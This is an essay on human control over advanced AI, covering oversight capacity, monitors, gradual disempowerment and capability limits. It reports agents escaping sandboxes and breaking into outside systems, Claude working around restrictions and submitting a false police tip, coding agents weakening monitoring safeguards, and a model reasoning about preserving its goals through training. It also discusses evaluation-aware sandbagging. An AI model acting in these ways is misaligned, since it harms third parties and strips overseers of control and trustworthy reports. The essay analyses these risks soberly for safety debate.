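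The agents' work is also growing faster than the time people have to watch it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by mid-August the company's agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human labour in its research organisation. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention. Planning was still a tiny part of the agents' work. People set the research priorities, judged which ideas to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

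Invention may be harder to hand over to AI than execution. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a new training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This is a single comparison, and agents would surely do better on some other inventions.

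Even so, AI seems to be speeding up its own development. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks put the pace between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier one. The October report found no significant speed-up from AI at Google DeepMind. Yet in late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless a great deal changed in a few weeks or they measure different things.

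Kelly wrote in May 2026 that people seemed close to making an AI that could make itself smarter but had not done so. Strictly speaking, they still haven't, because people remain part of the process. Their role is roughly that of the passenger in the driverless taxi, except that they still have to take over fairly often.

### Where guidance slipped

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' ability to attack computer systems, with some safeguards reduced. The models escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. For two weeks OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its defences. EconoTimes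 reports that California sued the company in November over what the state's attorney general said were at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their test environments.

Anthropic described similar trouble in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal, but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police objected that the company had taken two months to detect and report the tip.

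Training could explain these cases even if the agents have no desire to be free. Developers reward agents for finishing difficult tasks, and an agent that keeps trying after a program crashes may also keep trying after it reaches a limit. Mickey's makers had the same difficulty. The reports show that a limit may fail even when the developers who set it are watching for failures. They don't include how often agents stopped at a restriction, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is.

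### A horse that thinks about its training

Animals can also anticipate the people who guide them. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans watched for tiny movements people made when he reached the right number. If the questioner did not know the answer, Hans usually got it wrong. Hans could read people better than they realised, but he could not consider what his lessons were for or how they might change his future behaviour.

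Apollo Research, a safety lab, reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026) that GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, occasionally reasons without prompting about how its actions in training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Such occasional reasoning is weak evidence of a settled plan, but Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

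As a system becomes more capable, its behaviour becomes harder for a guide to interpret. Suppose one model behaves well because it has the aims its developers intended, and another because it expects the developers to change it otherwise. If both pass a test every time, the developers can't tell from the results which one they have. They need other evidence, such as how the model behaves when it has no reason to expect a test, or what happens inside the network. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) therefore considers whether a model is aware of being evaluated and underperforms on purpose.

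Lucas pointed out that central banks face a similar problem when people anticipate their policies. But a central bank does not rewrite those people's preferences, whereas training changes the system that anticipates it. A horse that dislikes the bit may pull against it, but it cannot decide to accept the bit today so that nobody will train the dislike out of it.

### What if the guided system understands more?

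In most of the successful examples of guidance, from sheepdogs to cockroaches, the guide understood more than what was being guided. If AI systems come to understand most things better than people do, the examples will no longer be evidence that people can guide such systems.

Norbert Wiener made an early version of this objection in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He had in mind programs such as Arthur Samuel's, which learned to play draughts better than Samuel did. Wiener argued that even if people might eventually understand any machine they built, this could take much longer than the machine needed to act, so their criticism might come too late to be useful. If people cannot interfere once a fast machine has started, he wrote, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

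Wiener also compared the machine to a clever Greek slave in ancient Rome, who must often have ended up directing a less intelligent master. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but Wiener thought that nobody could have both completely. Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine has no will and produces only what people have put into it. His reply was reasonable for a draughts program, but it is less reassuring for a network whose methods nobody put in. Wiener's point about speed also does not depend on the machine having a will.

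Ashby's law of requisite variety makes the objection more precise. Suppose an agent can get a job wrong in 1,000 ways that each need a different remedy, and its overseers can recognise and remedy 50 of them. If the law's condition holds, at least 1,000 ÷ 50 = 20 different outcomes remain, and people may want only one. A more capable agent can do a job in more ways, so it can also get the job wrong in more ways, while human attention stays much the same.

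The law concerns the number of different responses a controller has, though, not intelligence. Isolating the computer that runs an AI system is a single response that works against many kinds of misbehaviour, however intelligent the system is. But a system isolated so completely that nothing comes out is useless. Once people act on a system's code or advice, they have to judge it, and the variety of their own responses matters again.

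There is also some direct evidence that a weaker guide can train a stronger system. For *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used a small language model as the teacher of a much larger one. They measured how much of the gap the student closed:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the large model's score when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher scores 60, the ceiling is 80 and the student reaches 75, the student has recovered three quarters of the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 performed about as well as GPT-3.5, far above its teacher, so it evidently did not simply copy the teacher's mistakes. The method worked much less well for predicting which answers people prefer, which is closer to what developers need when they train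 a model to behave. The student in these experiments also had no aims of its own that might conflict with the teacher's.

### Losing influence without a revolt

Wiener describes a slave who outwits his master. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their civilisation even if no machine outwits anyone.

They start by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do most of this work more cheaply, that need weakens. A firm that keeps its human accountants pays more than a rival that replaces them with AI, so each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it. A government that gets most of its money from taxing wages cannot afford a general strike, but one that gets it from taxing a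 few AI companies perhaps can. States that rely on oil revenue already tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

Each change also weakens the means of correcting the others. Companies that have grown rich from AI can lobby against taxes on it, while AI-made news and entertainment shape what voters want. Chin and colleagues quote a description of the end of this process, when people would be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They also summarise a 2024 paper by Bales, which distinguishes between AI systems exercising power over people, leaving people unable to get what they want, and deciding humanity's future for it. Gradual disempowerment could bring about the last two even if every AI system did what its user asked, just as Schelling's families produced a segregated city that none of them had asked for.

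The argument is a forecast based on incentives, which do not always determine what happens. Norway struck oil in 1969 and stayed a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions that decided how to share the money. Voters who foresee the problem could use their power while they still have it to tax AI companies or require that people hold certain offices. AI systems might warn them. But Norway still needed its teachers, nurses and engineers, and its companies' competitors needed such workers too. Kulveit and colleagues describe a change that would affect nearly every kind of work in every country, so no example from outside that change can show that a democracy would withstand it.

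This is a harder objection to co-control than Wiener's. Unlike a shepherd, who controls the flock by controlling each sheep, people might keep good control of each AI agent and still find that the economy the agents make up has stopped responding to them.

### Can people set the goal and leave the rest?

People sometimes direct others who understand more than they do. A patient who cannot read a scan can still decide whether to have an operation, even though the surgeon knows more. Chin and colleagues argue that if control means setting goals and reliably reaching them, humanity could keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

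Liu and Xu take a similar view of goals. They hold that a society should decide questions such as whether a self-driving car gives priority to its passengers or to pedestrians, rather than leaving them to an algorithm or its programmers alone. They accept that people cannot directly supervise systems that act faster than humans can react. People would therefore have to use their final authority in advance, by deciding what a system may do, or afterwards, by deciding whether to keep using it.

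Using it afterwards works when people discover mistakes early and can undo them, as when a city changes a bad bus timetable. If the action is fast and irreversible, people must get the purpose right at the start, as Wiener required. The delivery company that based its bonus on scanned parcels shows how easily a measure can fall short of its purpose, even when the people who set it fully understood the work.

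The patient also has protections that an AI system does not automatically provide. Surgeons train for years under other surgeons who can judge their work, they can lose their licence, and they have bodies of their own and know what pain is. Most importantly, the patient can ask for a second opinion. If no human expert can judge the AI's work, that opinion will have to come from another machine.

### Machines that watch machines

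AI overseers would solve the problem of attention. A monitoring program can read everything an agent does, as fast as the agent does it, and alert a person only when something seems wrong. In Ashby's terms, it adds responses to the human side. OpenAI also hopes that an automated AI researcher could do safety research. The workweeks that OpenAI's staff devoted to safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September, though the company attributes this to new hires, transfers and the July incident.

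A second machine monitor helps more if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose an agent does 100 harmful things and the first monitor misses 10 of them. If the second also misses a tenth, independently of the first, it will miss about one of those 10. If it was trained similarly and misses half of what the first missed, five will go undetected. Each additional monitor of the same kind helps less.

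The overseer also tends to be the weaker party, because developers trust older and simpler models more. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play games in which one tried to keep another in check. They then estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 Elo points stronger, a gap at which a chess player would score about 9 percent. The estimate was about 52 percent for a debate, where the overseer judged arguments, but only 9 to 14 percent for three other games. Oversight of a stronger system is therefore possible, but its success depends heavily on how people set up the task, and even 52 percent is too low for a system that could do serious harm.

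AI agents can also interfere with the systems that oversee them. In October OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. An agent that maintains a company's software may end up maintaining the software that monitors it. People can forbid this, and presumably should, but somebody then has to check that the ban holds, which is work that delegation was supposed to save them.

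### Limiting capability to what safeguards support

If oversight weakens as the gap between AI and human ability grows, people could limit the gap. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company would first have to show that its safeguards were adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already said publicly that he hoped for a voluntary slowdown, and had called for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026).

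This reply addresses the capability objection more seriously than the others do. On this view, people may be unable to guide a system far more capable than they are, so they should not build one until they can. In the July incident, such a rule would have required checking whether the test environment could contain the models before anyone ran them.

It needs a measure of capability, and Pachocki suggested perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next word of a text:

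$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, and *N* is the number of words. A better model has a lower perplexity. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded within days, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make an agent better at its tasks without making it better at predicting text, so capability might keep rising despite a limit on perplexity.

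Showing that safeguards are adequate is no easier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring companies to write structured safety documentation before they continue any major reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls that an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour not seen at the level below. AI developers have to make the case for a model that differs from all the models they have tested, whereas aircraft engineers can test a wing to destruction and build the next one the same way.

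Outsiders would also have to be able to check the argument, and companies currently decide what outsiders see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and Anthropic gave it more access than most companies give anyone. But a rival deciding whether to keep to an agreed limit would want to see the evidence as well as the conclusions.

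Limits can also move the work elsewhere. In August OpenAI tightened security around Astra, a model that might have had dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing it assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while the amount for its other models rose by 17.2 percent, making up about 85 percent of the loss. The other models must therefore have started with about three times as much computing. If Astra-class models had 100 units and the others about 290, Astra-class models lost 59, the others gained 50, and the total fell by only about 2 percent. The tighter security kept a risky model in a safer place, as OpenAI wanted, but it hardly slowed the company down. A limit on one company could similarly send researchers and money to its competitors, which is why Altman and Brockman want an agreement and why OpenAI also asks governments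 to help with monitoring and incentives.

### Must people always keep control?

On the day that Altman and Brockman made their proposal, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

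The demand makes more sense if it means that people keep choosing the goals and can still stop a system than if it means that they command every action. Companies that use AI agents already break the stricter version, since their agents do hours of work that nobody directs. The looser version leaves room for co-control over how a system reaches its goals. But it conflicts with Kelly's further claim that creators must share their destiny with their creations, at least if sharing a destiny means that people can no longer switch the systems off.

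The difficult part of Burnham's demand for human control is the word "always". Some philosophers would object that permanent control might wrong a machine with moral status, and Anthropic's constitution treats the present restrictions as suited to a period in which nobody can verify what a model values. Burnham's demand makes no allowance for either concern. Still, there is a case for it, because people can relax control later if they find good reason to, but may be unable to regain it from a system more capable than they are. Too much caution is therefore usually the mistake they can correct. Caution also has drawbacks, such as leaving a patient waiting for a treatment that AI might have found sooner.

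A principle also needs somebody to enforce it. OpenAI could halt its training runs in July because it had noticed the break-in, owned the computers and was willing to lose two weeks. An international agreement would have to make companies halt training even when they have noticed nothing or do not want to stop. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, so for now the British demand does not oblige any company to keep the ability to switch off its systems.
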